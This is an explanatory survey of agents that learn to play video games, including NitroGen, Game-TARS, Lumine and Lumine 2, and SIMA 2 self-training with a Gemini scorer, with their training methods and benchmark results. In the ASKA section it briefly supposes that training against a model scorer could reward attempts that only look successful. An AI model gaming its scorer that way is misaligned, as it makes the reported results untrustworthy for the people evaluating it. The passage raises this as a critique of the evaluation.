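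For the second step, the team used the overlay software to draw gamepads with known button and stick positions on top of game footage, which gave it 8 million labeled frames without hand labeling. The supplement to *NitroGen* (2026) reports 438 controller designs. The team varied their size and transparency and added video compression blur.

To check the readings, Magne and colleagues recorded people playing six games and logged their true inputs. Button accuracy averaged 96%, and R² for stick positions averaged 0.84. Results varied by controller, with R² for the sticks ranging from 0.92 on Xbox One overlays to 0.77 on PlayStation 5 overlays. The button figure probably overstates the system's accuracy a little, because most buttons are up at any given moment and "not pressed" is usually correct.

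Even if the overlay were read perfectly, the data would still contain some noise. The overlay can lag slightly behind the player's inputs. Players also change the stick sensitivity or swap buttons, so the same press can trigger a jump in one video and an attack in another.

The collection includes more than 1,000 games, but the hours of video are spread very unevenly among them. Fifteen games have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the total, while 233 others have less than an hour each. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours and platformers, which are about running and jumping, for 18%. Strategy and simulation games are scarce because people tend to play them with a keyboard and mouse.

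### From one picture to sixteen moves

The NitroGen policy has 500 million parameters. Its design comes from GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots, but omits the part that processes language. It takes a single 256×256 image and produces the next 16 steps of gamepad input, each consisting of 16 buttons and two stick positions. Producing several steps at once made its movements more consistent. Magne and colleagues also tried giving it earlier frames but found no benefit, probably because the current frame in an action game is usually enough to decide what to do next.

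The network generates actions by flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in small steps. During training, the team mixes the player's action a with random noise ε:

a_s = (1 − s)ε + s·a

When s is 0, the mixture is pure noise, and when s is 1, it is the player's action. The network receives the image, the mixture and s, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. If the player pushed a stick to 0.8 and the noise was −0.4, the correct direction is 1.2. To play, the network starts from fresh noise and takes 16 steps. At each step, it predicts a direction and adds one sixteenth of it to the current value. If it predicts 1.2 every time, each step adds 0.075, and the 16 steps take the stick from −0.4 to 0.8.

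Flow matching suits recordings in which people react differently to the same scene. If half the players dodge an attack to the left and half to the right, a network that predicts the average movement would leave the character standing still, and the attack would hit. Flow matching can produce either dodge, depending on the starting noise.

### Success in ten games

The benchmark covers ten commercial games, with three tasks in each, such as beating a boss, reaching a location or using a mechanic specific to that game. The policy tried each task five times, without fine-tuning, and people judged the results.

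| Type of game | Combat | Navigation | Game-specific tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D (five games) | 61.2% | 55.0% | 56.3% |
| 2D, seen from above (two games) | 46.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| 2D, seen from the side (three games) | 44.8% | 37.9% | 54.0% |

One set of weights produced all these completion rates, a considerable achievement for a policy trained only on noisy video. The differences between types of game are less certain, because the two top-down games had only 30 attempts in total, or about ten for each kind of task.

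The team trained this policy on its whole collection, so these rates do not measure play in held-out games. Some of the games have fixed levels that the policy may have seen in the videos, while others generate new levels each time. Magne and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of game, so memorized layouts do not explain the results.

The test software also paused each game while the network computed its next actions, by controlling the clock that the game uses to keep time. Magne and colleagues replayed recorded human inputs with and without pauses, and the replays drifted from the original play after about the same time in both cases. Pausing therefore does not seem to alter the games' physics, but it removes the time pressure that a human player faces.

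### Leaving one game out

To test transfer, the team pretrained NitroGen on every game except one, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of video from the missing game. They compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and was trained on the same data from that game with the same amount of computing, so only the pretraining differed. They ran this test on two games, a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle, and a 3D action role-playing game.

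| Held-out game | Data from that game | Tasks | Pretrained | From scratch | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roguelike | 60 hours | All | 53.0% | 48.1% | 10% |
| Roguelike | 120 hours | All | 65.6% | 57.8% | 13% |
| Roguelike | 240 hours | All | 81.0% | 76.0% | 7% |
| Action role-playing | 30 hours | Combat | 73.3% | 48.3% | 52% |
| Action role-playing | 30 hours | Navigation | 60.0% | 48.0% | 25% |
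| Action role-playing | 30 hours | Game-specific | 66.6% | 63.3% | 5% |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 52%" is its best single result, from the combat row, where pretraining raised performance from 48.3% to 73.3%. That is a relative gain of 52%, or 25 percentage points. The average gain of about 10% comes from the three roguelike rows and describes a whole game. An NVIDIA announcement wrongly describes the 52% as a gain over "previous state-of-the-art methods", because the comparison was with the same network without pretraining.

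In the role-playing game, pretraining helped most with combat and navigation and hardly helped with tasks built on the game's own mechanics. As with SIMA, the skills that carried over best were the ones many games share. Luo and colleagues describe a pretraining study of 120 configurations in which skill with the controls likewise carried over more widely than knowledge of particular worlds. Magne and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in the roguelike to its unusual look and rules. The amount of data may also have contributed, because pretraining had more to add in the role-playing test, which used only 30 hours.

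In the roguelike, more data from the game itself helped more than pretraining on all the other games. Doubling the data from 60 to 120 hours improved the network trained from scratch by 9.7 points, while pretraining improved it by 4.9. Even the smallest amount tested, 30 hours, is far more practice than the beginners in SIMA 2's tests needed to improve.

The experiment has no zero-shot result, so it doesn't show how NitroGen would do in a held-out game before fine-tuning. The original abstract claimed effective transfer to unseen games, and Magne and colleagues added the words "when fine-tuned" in the version published in June 2026.

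### Labeling games that show no controller

Most gameplay videos have no overlay, and NitroGen's data includes few keyboard-and-mouse games. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) returned to inverse dynamics and tried to make one model work across many games. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games in a month, and the team trained its model, Generalist-IDM, on 259 hours from 20 of those games. The computing for training cost about $800.

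The Generalist-IDM predicts the next key or mouse event and its time, rather than an action at fixed intervals, so it doesn't have to process long stretches without input. It also receives frames from 100 milliseconds into the future. In tests on six training games, removing those frames cut keyboard accuracy from 73% to 39% and left the predicted mouse movements almost unrelated to the real ones.

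The harder test used two games that were not in its training data. For comparison, Choi and colleagues trained a specialist model on each game, but with only 2.3 hours of recordings per game.

| Model | Keyboard accuracy, Battlefield 6 | Keyboard accuracy, Ogu and the Secret Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist, zero-shot | 47.8% | 27.8% |
| Generalist, given a short labeled example | 52.6% | 28.0% |
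| Generalist, fine-tuned | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Specialist | 62.4% | 11.7% |

*D2E* reports in its running text that the generalist reached 63% keyboard accuracy in Battlefield 6, a shooter, and did as well as the specialist or slightly better. The detailed results contradict this for the keyboard but support it for the direction of mouse movements, where the two models were about equally good. In Ogu, a 2D puzzle adventure, the generalist more than doubled the specialist's accuracy but still got most key presses wrong.

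The short example helped most with the size of mouse movements. Players set different mouse sensitivities, so the same camera turn may need a small or large hand movement. In Battlefield 6, the generalist's movements were more than three times too large without an example, but within about 7% of the right size with one, without any change to its weights.

Choi and colleagues then labeled 1,055 hours of YouTube video, but all of it came from the 20 games in the model's training data. They used these labeled videos to pretrain models for robots and did not train an agent to play games. *D2E* therefore shows that one inverse dynamics model can partly label an unfamiliar game, but it does not show that a policy could learn to play well from those labels.

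### Habits without goals

NitroGen has no input for an instruction, so it does whatever players tended to do in similar scenes. Magne and colleagues chose benchmark tasks in which the opening picture makes the right behavior clear. The completion rates therefore don't measure how well NitroGen follows requests, and they are not comparable with SIMA's.

The policy also has only one frame of context, so it cannot tell which way a platform is moving or remember a locked door it passed a minute ago. It can fight an enemy on the screen, but it cannot keep track of a longer-term goal, such as what it entered a building to do.

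Magne and colleagues suggest adding language and reinforcement learning in later training. Training with language would require instructions that match the gameplay, which overlay videos do not supply. Baker and colleagues had tried using the spoken commentary in Minecraft videos for this, but in preliminary experiments the policy became only weakly steerable.

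## Game-TARS, Lumine and Lumine 2: language models trained on keyboard and mouse play

NitroGen could not follow instructions, and it chose each action from a single frame. Game-TARS, Lumine and Lumine 2 address both problems by starting from a vision-language model, as SIMA 2 does. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, developed Game-TARS and Lumine in late 2025. A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore released Lumine 2 in December 2026. All three agents learn mainly from recordings of people playing with a keyboard and mouse, and use the same controls themselves.

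### Three basic actions for hundreds of games

The agent in *Game-TARS* (2025) can move the mouse by a certain distance, click a mouse button, press one or more keys, or do nothing. Many agents that operate computers use higher-level commands, such as "double-click at this point", which depend on the program or operating system. With Game-TARS's simpler actions, a recording of a racing game has the same format as a recording of someone filling in a spreadsheet, so both can train the same network.

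This format needs a lot of data. When trained on less than 10 billion tokens, agents that used it did no better in Minecraft than agents with higher-level commands, and often did worse. The ByteDance team therefore trained Game-TARS on more than 500 billion tokens. The main stage used about 20,000 hours of play from roughly 100 games, and a second stage used about 2,000 hours from roughly 500 games. The team also included ordinary images and text, and records of agents writing programs, doing research and using desktop software.

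In the recordings, the logged key presses and mouse movements lagged slightly behind the video, so a frame could already show the result of an action that the network was supposed to predict. The network would have become an inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from their results, instead of a policy. To correct the timing, the team tracked the mouse cursor on the screen and matched its movements to the log.

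After the main stage, Game-TARS tended to press the keys that were common in its data. If the prompt gave the up arrow as the jump key, the agent might still press the space bar. In the second stage, the team therefore swapped keys at random and gave the new keys in the prompt. In one clip, for example, X might replace W as the key for walking forward. The agent could then predict the right key only by using the prompt.

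The team treated mouse sensitivity in a similar way, multiplying all mouse movements in a clip by a random factor. The agent then has to judge from its earlier movements how far a given mouse movement turns the view, a skill that is useful in an unfamiliar game. Choi and colleagues had met the same problem in *D2E*.

### Giving repeated actions less weight

A player who runs across a field holds down the same key for several seconds. In the Game-TARS data, more than 90% of actions repeated the previous action. A network trained on such data can score well by copying its last action, but it will then keep running when it should stop and open a door.

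Baker and colleagues had dealt with a related problem in Minecraft by removing the moments when players did nothing. However, waiting is sometimes the right thing to do. The Game-TARS team kept all the actions and gave repeated ones less weight in the training loss:

L = −Σ wₜ log P(aₜ | Hₜ)

wₜ = γ^(kₜ − 1)

Here Hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and kₜ is the number of consecutive steps, including the current one, with the same action. The team set γ to 1/2, so a new action has a weight of 1, its first repetition 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on.

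Suppose a player holds W for 20 steps and then presses F to open a chest. The ordinary loss gives all 21 predictions equal weight. With the new weights, the 20 W steps have a combined weight of almost exactly 2 and the F press has a weight of 1, so the F press accounts for about a third of the total.

The team compared networks trained with and without these weights.

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Less weight on repeats |
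|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, all actions | 59% | 47% |
| Correct predictions, non-repeated actions | 12% | 39% |
| Success in combat tasks | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in menu tasks | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Success in exploration and object tasks | 44.9% | 46.2% |

The network that predicted players' actions less accurately overall was better at playing. This helps explain why Abi Raad and colleagues found prediction accuracy a poor guide to SIMA's performance. A network may achieve high accuracy mostly by predicting that the player will carry on as before.

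### Reasoning only at key moments

Game-TARS can write a short thought before it acts. To collect examples, the team asked players to speak their thoughts aloud at least three times a minute during play, then transcribed and tidied the recordings. This avoids using another model to infer the player's thoughts afterwards, as SIMA 2 did with Gemini Pro. But some players stopped playing while they talked, so many of their thoughts had no accompanying action.

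The team therefore looked for moments where a thought would be useful. They first had Game-TARS predict the players' actions without reasoning. When it got an action wrong, it wrote a thought and tried again. The team kept the thought only if the new prediction matched the player's action. A few unhelpful thoughts could still pass this filter by luck.

They then compared this "sparse thinking" with never thinking and with thinking at every step.

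| Test | Never | At every step | At key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, success rate | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| Doom, reward | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Racing game, time to first checkpoint | 12.4 s | 11.3 s | 9.3 s |
| 2048, score | 445 | 986 | 924 |
| Average tokens produced | 22 | 68 | 37 |

In 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles together, the agent scored more than twice as high with thinking as without it. In Doom, a fast shooter, it did best without thinking. Thinking at every step also gave the agent more chances to reason incorrectly. Sometimes it stopped acting because it wrongly concluded that it had already reached a goal.

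Written thoughts also serve as a longer memory. Images take up many tokens, so Game-TARS discards those from older steps but keeps any thoughts attached to those steps. This lets it retain an outline of more than 2,000 steps.

### Minecraft, web games and a shooter

The ByteDance team tested Game-TARS on MCU, a collection of more than 800 Minecraft tasks with written instructions. They prepared a new starting world for each task, made sure the task could be completed within 600 steps, and ran it at least three times. The tasks involve exploring and handling objects, using menus such as the crafting screen, or fighting.

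The team compared Game-TARS with several earlier agents, including STEVE-1; OpenHA, which was built for Minecraft; and UI-TARS-1.5, which ByteDance developed for computer use. The "mini" version of Game-TARS uses 2.5 billion of its language model's parameters at a time. The "dense" version started from a different vision-language model and was trained further only on games.

| Agent | Exploration and objects | Menus | Combat |
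|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| OpenHA | 30.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 31.0% |
| Game-TARS, dense | 50.4% | 39.1% | 38.1% |
| Game-TARS, mini | 72.0% | 55.4% | 66.1% |

*Game-TARS* describes this as about twice the success rate of the previous best model. Game-TARS-mini averaged 64.5% over the three groups, which is about twice OpenHA's 31.5% but closer to 1.8 times UI-TARS-1.5's 36.6%.

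Game-TARS had trained on a large amount of Minecraft play, so this tests it on new tasks and starting worlds in a familiar game. SIMA 2 had a harder problem because it had never trained on Minecraft play.

The results show that practice in other games can help. When the team added 200 billion tokens from other games to the training data, success in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65%. Adding ordinary images and text and records of other computer use raised it to 72%. The extra data also meant much more training, but none of it was practice at Minecraft. Gato showed the opposite on Atari, where a network trained only on Atari did better than the one trained on everything.

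The team tested Game-TARS on four 3D browser games from the website Poki that were absent from its training: a racing game, a jumping game, a flying game and Temple Run, in which a character runs forward without stopping. Game-TARS-mini beat people who were new to the games at jumping and flying, and came close to them in most of the others. The team also tested GPT-5, and gave both it and Game-TARS the basic rules in writing.

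These tests were short and favourable to the models. The jumping game and Temple Run each lasted 20 seconds. The games paused while a model computed its next action, but did not pause for human players. The team counted only the best of at least five runs. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). The human score was also the best among at least four people, so selection raised both scores.

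The shooter test used ViZDoom, a research version of Doom, and measured average reward on four maps. Game-TARS-mini outscored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of them. It looked around corners before moving and dodged projectiles. Its training had included other shooting games, but not ViZDoom. The general-purpose models were leading systems in 2025 but had no comparable training on game controls. Much stronger general-purpose models have since appeared, so the comparison may no longer hold.

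### Lumine learns one game in three stages

Game-TARS trained on hundreds of games. A second ByteDance project, *Lumine* (2025), trained an agent in only one, Genshin Impact, and aimed for much longer tasks. Genshin Impact is an online role-playing game in which the player explores a large 3D world, fights monsters, solves puzzles and follows a long story. Contractors started new accounts and played through Mondstadt, the first region, which took about 30 hours on average.

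The agent, Lumine, began as Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its training had three stages.

1. **Play.** The model learned to predict players' actions from 1,731 hours of recordings, almost all without instructions. The team had removed 95% of the idle moments.
2. **Instructions.** It then trained on 200 hours of play with written instructions.
3. **Reasoning.** Finally, it trained on 15 hours of play from the first act of the story, for which annotators had written 15,000 short thoughts explaining the players' decisions.

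Most of the data is inexpensive because it needs no labels. After the first stage, the model could pick flowers, talk to characters and fight nearby enemies. But it had trouble stopping what it was doing to do something else, such as walking past those enemies to reach a particular place.

The second stage therefore focuses on moments when players switched activities. Annotators labelled 165 hours of play with 38 kinds of activity, and the team trained a small model to label the rest. Where the label changed, say from fighting to exploring, the team took a four-second clip and asked GPT-4.1 to write a suitable instruction. At these moments, an agent can't predict the player's next move by assuming the previous activity will continue, so the instruction helps. SIMA's setter-solver recordings were also meant to link requests to actions, but they required two people.

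The team also compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter one. Both improved during the first 1,200 hours of recordings. After that, the smaller model kept getting better at predicting actions but got worse at completing tasks, while the larger one continued to improve at both.

The team tested how well Lumine followed instructions using 141 tasks that involved collecting things, fighting, talking to characters or solving puzzles. Some took place in later regions with unfamiliar objects and enemies. Lumine completed more than 80% of short tasks, which lasted from about ten seconds to several minutes.

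### Acting every thirtieth of a second

Lumine receives five images per second, so it has 200 milliseconds for each decision. A person may press and release a key more than once in that time, so Lumine produces actions in chunks. For every image, it writes one mouse movement followed by six sets of keys, each lasting 33 milliseconds.

In one example, a treasure chest is to the right. Lumine turns the view 92 units right and holds Shift and W for three chunks to dash forward. To open the chest, it then presses F for two chunks while still moving forward, and F alone in the last chunk.

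The first chunk is ready after about 114 milliseconds, and the game can start carrying it out while the model writes the next. Later chunks take 3 milliseconds each on average and 12 at most, less than the 33 milliseconds the game takes to carry one out. Many software changes together made the model 25 times faster, and reaching this speed also required four data-center graphics processors. When Lumine writes a thought first, the delay rises to about 234 milliseconds and the character briefly stands idle, but play still looks smooth because thoughts are infrequent.

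Lumine therefore played in real time, while the browser games paused for Game-TARS. But Lumine always acted on a picture about 200 milliseconds old, which can matter in a fast fight.

It keeps up to 20 images, or four seconds of play, in memory, along with its most recent thought. It clears the images each time it writes a new thought. The team had found that constantly dropping the oldest image while reusing earlier computations made performance worse on long tasks, and regularly clearing all the images reduced the problem.

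### From one storyline to other games

After all three stages, Lumine completed the main story of Mondstadt about as fast as a person, who takes about five hours. The team then tested it on progressively less familiar material.

| Mission | Usual length or mission time | What Lumine had trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Mondstadt, Act I | 1 hour | Play and written thoughts |
| Mondstadt, Acts II and III | 4 hours | Play, but no written thoughts |
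| First mission in Liyue, the next region | 1 hour | Genshin Impact, but not this region |
| A mission in Wuthering Waves | 100 minutes | No play from this game |
| First chapter of Honkai: Star Rail | 5 hours | No play from this game |

Lumine completed all of them, including the last two zero-shot in held-out games. Those two were much longer than the ten-second tasks of the first SIMA agent.

Both games are similar to Genshin Impact, however. Wuthering Waves is also an open-world action role-playing game in which the player climbs, glides, switches between characters and follows markers to the next objective, and many of the controls are the same. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer as Genshin Impact and has similar menus, conversations and quest markers, but its fights are turn-based and its world is divided into separate areas. Lumine's success in Honkai: Star Rail is more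 surprising because its combat skills from Genshin Impact could not carry over directly, although the game also has an automatic battle mode. The results in these two games don't show how well Lumine would play a racing or strategy game.

### Lumine 2 has a longer memory and needs only one graphics card

Lumine 2 combines Lumine's long missions with a much wider range of games. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports more than 10,000 hours of training play from 134 games, or about 75 hours per game on average. The model builds on Qwen3.5-9B, a newer open vision-language model.

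| | Lumine | Lumine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Play used in training | 1,731 hours, one game | Over 10,000 hours, 134 games |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 9.7 billion |
| Recent images | Up to 20 (4 seconds) | Up to 120 (24 seconds) |
| Earlier reasoning | The latest thought | Up to 15 episodes, covering several minutes |
| Hardware during play | Four data-center processors | One RTX 5090, shared with the game |

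Lumine 2's memory contains recent images and older episodes of reasoning. The images can show that an enemy has just run behind a wall, while the older episodes can record that the agent picked up a key two minutes ago, after the images of the key are gone. Unlike the first Lumine, Lumine 2 can keep several past episodes of reasoning at once.

Sliding-And-Sawtooth Hybrid inference (SASH) maintains both histories. The name suggests that one part of the memory moves forward steadily while another repeatedly fills up and is cut back, so that a graph of its length looks like the teeth of a saw. The total length stays within a fixed limit, so a session can continue indefinitely.

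Several features make this possible on a consumer graphics card. Local Model Watch's *「Lumine2-GGUF」ゲーム操作特化型視覚言語モデル* (2026), a summary of the model's documentation, says that 24 of the network's 32 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary. The other eight use ordinary attention, which stores information about every token in the context. The game-playing software also stores numbers in an 8-bit format. At one byte per parameter, the weights would take up about 9.7 gigabytes.

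Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that the agent uses 14.1 gigabytes of video memory in total, which leaves room on the graphics card for the game. A step takes 136 milliseconds on average, within the 200 that Lumine 2 has for each action. Training, by contrast, used 256 H100 processors.

### Familiar games, a new expansion and unfamiliar games

Lumine 2 is the first agent to complete the main stories of modern big-budget games. Its results fall into three groups by how much it had practised.

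| Familiarity | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Game in training | Cyberpunk 2077 | Main story completed in 23.7 hours |
| Game in training | Marvel's Spider-Man 2 | Main story completed in about 23 hours |
| Game in training | Genshin Impact, new account | Mondstadt story completed in 14.3 hours |
| Game in training | World of Warcraft, new character | Level 31 reached in 21 hours |
| New expansion of a game in training | Cyberpunk 2077: Phantom Liberty | Main story completed |
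| Game absent from training | 14 games, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero | Hours of progress, but no reported completion of a whole game |

Cyberpunk 2077 is a role-playing game set in a future city, with driving, shooting, conversations and many menus. According to Faisal, an average player needs about 27.3 hours for the main story, so Lumine 2 was slightly faster. This doesn't necessarily make it a better player, because people stop to explore and the agent had trained on recordings of the same game. Still, it had to make usable decisions five times a second for almost a whole day, more than 400,000 in total.

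The 14.3 hours in Genshin Impact probably cover a different amount of play from the five-hour story that the first Lumine completed, so the longer time may not mean that Lumine 2 was slower. Lumine 2 started from a new account, and a new player has to gain levels before the later acts become available.

Phantom Liberty is better evidence of generalization because Lumine 2 had never trained on the expansion. Its story, characters and part of its map are new, so the agent could not repeat missions from its recordings. But the expansion keeps the main game's controls, menus, weapons and most of its rules.

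Only the 14 unseen games test whether Lumine 2 can cope with a different game, and its results in them are less complete. Lumine 2 made hours of progress, far more than SIMA 2 showed in The Gunk, where a person guided it through the first 15 to 20 minutes. However, the first hours of a game are usually the easiest, because enemies are weaker and on-screen instructions explain the controls. An agent could get through those hours and still fail when it has to combine what it has learned.

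Honkai: Star Rail also closely resembles Genshin Impact, which was in the training data. With 134 training games, many unseen games will closely resemble at least one of them. Lumine 2's results would be easier to interpret if they were grouped by how much each new game resembles the training games.

### Mistakes, retries and human help

Kaneko (2026), in *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる*, a report in the Japanese games press, notes that Lumine 2 plays some games better than others and can be quite clumsy. It also often reasons in Chinese when the game's text is in English. The team released a second version that uses more English, but has tested that version less thoroughly.

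Faisal says the agent played Cyberpunk 2077 on its own, without access to the game's code or hidden information. But Faisal also points out that the published material gives no success rate for each game and no count of retries. The 23.7-hour completion time therefore doesn't show how reliable the agent is. That run could be typical or the best of several, and the agent may have lost the same fight many times before winning it, since games of this kind let players reload and try again.

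People also give the agent a prompt written for each game and an instruction describing the task. This is much less help than a person giving directions throughout, but the prompt could explain controls or rules that a player would otherwise have to discover.

The model's documentation recommends supervising the agent because its key presses and clicks go to the whole computer and can land outside the game window if another window opens. The developers advise running it on a separate machine without personal data. A keyboard shortcut stops the agent at any time.

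### Is control still the main problem?

Zou concludes that basic control is no longer the main bottleneck for Lumine 2. Its recurring failures point instead to problems with memory and in-context learning (learning from what happens during a session without changing the weights). This would be a considerable change from SIMA 2, whose developers listed precise keyboard and mouse control among its weaknesses a year earlier.

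The completed stories support the first half of this conclusion, because an agent that could not aim, drive or use menus would not reach the end of Cyberpunk 2077. But an agent can finish a story even if it needs many attempts to get past some obstacles, so without a count of retries, it is hard to tell how well Lumine 2 fights. Its control may also be weaker in games that punish small errors or allow only one attempt.

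The second half is plausible given how little the agent can remember. Its 24 seconds of images cover less than a three-thousandth of the Cyberpunk 2077 run, and its older thoughts go back only a few minutes. It could still finish the story because the game lists missions, shows the current objective and marks where to go next, so the agent has less to remember. The first Lumine's tests included following such markers, which shows how much these games rely on them.

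A game without markers would be a harder test of memory. If a character mentioned the code for a door an hour before the player reached it, Lumine 2 would no longer remember the conversation, unless the game recorded the code. A task can take many hours but require only a few minutes of memory, so the length of a completed game is a poor measure of what an agent can remember.

More memory would not necessarily produce better learning. Suppose a boss always raises its left arm before a dangerous attack. An agent may have several failed attempts in its context and still not work out that it should dodge when the arm goes up. AdA learned to use earlier attempts because its training rewarded success over repeated trials of the same task. Behavior cloning provides a weaker incentive to do this, because the network can often predict the player's next action from the current scene alone.

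Randomly changing the keys and mouse sensitivity, as Game-TARS does, is one way to strengthen that incentive, because the agent has to use its context to find out how the controls work. For some games, Game-TARS also gave the agent video clips showing what each action did, and sometimes hid the written explanation so that the agent had to learn from the clips. Such training teaches an agent to adjust to new controls, but to find out how a new enemy behaves or what an unfamiliar object is for, it has to try things and draw conclusions from the results.

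## Agents that train in machine-made games or set their own tasks

Even Lumine 2's recordings cover only 134 games, and each additional game requires more people and more hours of play. Several projects have therefore tried to replace some of this human work with programs or other models that set the tasks, demonstrate them, judge the attempts and sometimes build the games. XLand did this in 2021 with games that all shared the same objects and controls, while the newer systems aim to produce agents that can play games made for people.

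### SIMA 2 practises in ASKA

SIMA 2 failed most tasks in ASKA, the held-out Viking survival game. In a further experiment involving three models, the agent practised in ASKA without any human recordings of the game.

1. **Task setter.** A Gemini model proposes something the agent could probably do from its current position, such as gathering berries.
2. **Agent.** SIMA 2 attempts the task with the keyboard and mouse.
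3. **Scorer.** Another Gemini model receives the instruction and a video of the attempt, and gives a score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success.

The agent trains on the scored attempts and then tries again. The scorer follows written criteria, which cover both completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. The team set these criteria by comparing the scores with people's preferences between pairs of recordings from a small set of attempts.

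The team first ran the loop without the task setter, on a fixed set of tasks such as "Extinguish the campfire" and "Open the workshop hut menu". At the start, SIMA 2 succeeded on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. It had learned, for example, to recognize a rain collector and to put out a fire.

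However, the reported score is the one the agent was trained to raise, on the same tasks. If the scorer sometimes gives high marks to attempts that only look successful, training will encourage those attempts and raise the reported score. The comparison with people has the same weakness, and a person who wanders on the way to the berries also loses points for unnecessary actions. The team had already measured zero-shot play in ASKA with tests that check the text on screen, but it reports the self-training results in Gemini's scores.

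A separate test partly answers this objection. The team ran the full loop, with the task setter focused on skills the agent needed to advance in the game. The agent initially struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which is quite unlike those in the training games, but eventually learned to use it. The team then started a new game and guided the agent through the technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to unlock others. The self-trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

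The game determines whether a player can build a shelter, so the agent cannot get one just by receiving a high score from the scorer. This is good evidence that self-training taught the agent real skills. It does not confirm the success rate on the fixed tasks, because the team trained the agent differently for the technology-tree test. A person also chose each step, and the team does not report how much the result varied between attempts.

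ASKA is no longer a held-out game once SIMA 2 has trained itself on it. The experiment shows that SIMA 2 can learn a new game without recordings of it, but the agent began with skills learned from human play in other games.

### Practice in generated scenes

The team also tried self-training in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model. Genie 3 generates a scene from a text description or a starting image, and a user can explore it with a keyboard and mouse. It could in principle supply an endless variety of places to practise, without the need to license or install any games.

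The agent practised in photorealistic city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, where one task was to walk to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

The gains in natural scenes are more convincing than the fixed-task result in ASKA because the agent had not trained on the natural-scene tasks. Gemini still gave all the scores. Genie 3 generates images instead of running a programmed game, so there is no inventory or list of object positions to check the scores against.

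Most of the tasks involved navigation, which had already transferred well between games for the first SIMA agent. Walking to a mushroom takes much the same skill as walking to a shop counter. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can improve its navigation in generated worlds, but not that it can learn a new game's rules there. It also predates Genie 4 (October 2026), so it does not show whether the newer model's worlds are better for training.

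### Player-1 practises in sixteen small games

In a programmed game, software can read the score directly, so no model has to judge a video. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 16 small 2D and 3D games around skills that many larger games share. Five involve combat, four driving, four navigation, two aiming, and one crafting and equipping items in a menu. An agent might earn 1 point for each enemy it defeats or checkpoint it passes.

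Player-1 still uses some human play. The team first trained two open vision-language models, Qwen3.5-9B and a larger one, on 16.4 hours of recordings of people playing 172 games, with goals and reasoning added by Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team then used reinforcement learning in the 16 games. In each episode, the training software varied the colors, camera, layout and how strongly the controls responded.

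Because the games score differently, Player-1 needs a correction like the one in PopArt. An action's advantage, A, is how much better things went after it than the network had predicted. The team rescales it within each game:

Ã = (A − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the advantages from that game in the current batch.

The gains from reinforcement learning were very uneven, as these results for the 9-billion-parameter model show.

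| Test | After human recordings | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Minecraft combat, success | 12.5% | 52.3% |
| Minecraft gathering, success | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| GameWorld, progress | 31.4% | 34.5% |
| GameWorld, success | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Ouyang and colleagues report an overall rise in Minecraft from 10.5% to 38.3%, but 200 of the 300 tasks involve combat. Minecraft was also among the games in the human recordings, so these are new tasks in a familiar game. The model gained only about 3 percentage points on GameWorld, which covers a much wider range, with 170 tasks in 34 browser games.

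The machine-made practice helped far more when the model had also trained on a small amount of recorded human play. On a subset of 100 Minecraft tasks, the model succeeded 17.7% of the time after training on recordings alone, 16.7% after reinforcement learning alone, and 51.7% after both. The untrained model struggled to coordinate the controls, so it probably had too few successes to learn from.

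The team also let the model play Watch Dogs 2, a commercial game absent from both stages of training. The model walked through the streets, found a car and drove off. The demonstration is encouraging, but the team gives no success rate.

### Game2Player adapts existing web games

Player-1's games had to be built for the purpose, but *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses games that people had already made and put on the web. Coding agents turned these games into training environments, and machines supply the tasks, the tests for success and the demonstrations. The collection has 568 games in more than 25 genres, with 3,436 tasks.

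A coding agent called the Builder finds where a game stores its internal data. For each task, it then writes a starting situation, a progress measure from 0 to 1 and a success test. In a mining game, for example, progress rises with each delivery of iron, and success requires buying the first drill. Once the Builder has fixed its list of tasks, it cannot make a hard one easier.

Two kinds of player then attempt every task. The Coding Player writes a program that plays using data about things a person could see on the screen. The VLM Player is a vision-language model that plays from screenshots and writes a short note explaining each action. Both report faults to the Builder, which checks the recording before making repairs. In the puzzle game There Is No Game, the Coding Player detected that progress always stopped at 0.9. All nine of that game's tasks were faulty without such reports and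 worked after the repair.

In a trial on 20 games, the reports raised the share of correctly built tasks from 65% to 72%. With a stronger model as the Builder, about 94% were correct with or without reports, but the reports still helped the Coding Player solve more tasks. A collection built this way can therefore contain many faulty tasks, which matters less for training than for testing. People reviewed all 287 tasks in PlayerBench, a set of 50 games held out for testing, and found no errors.

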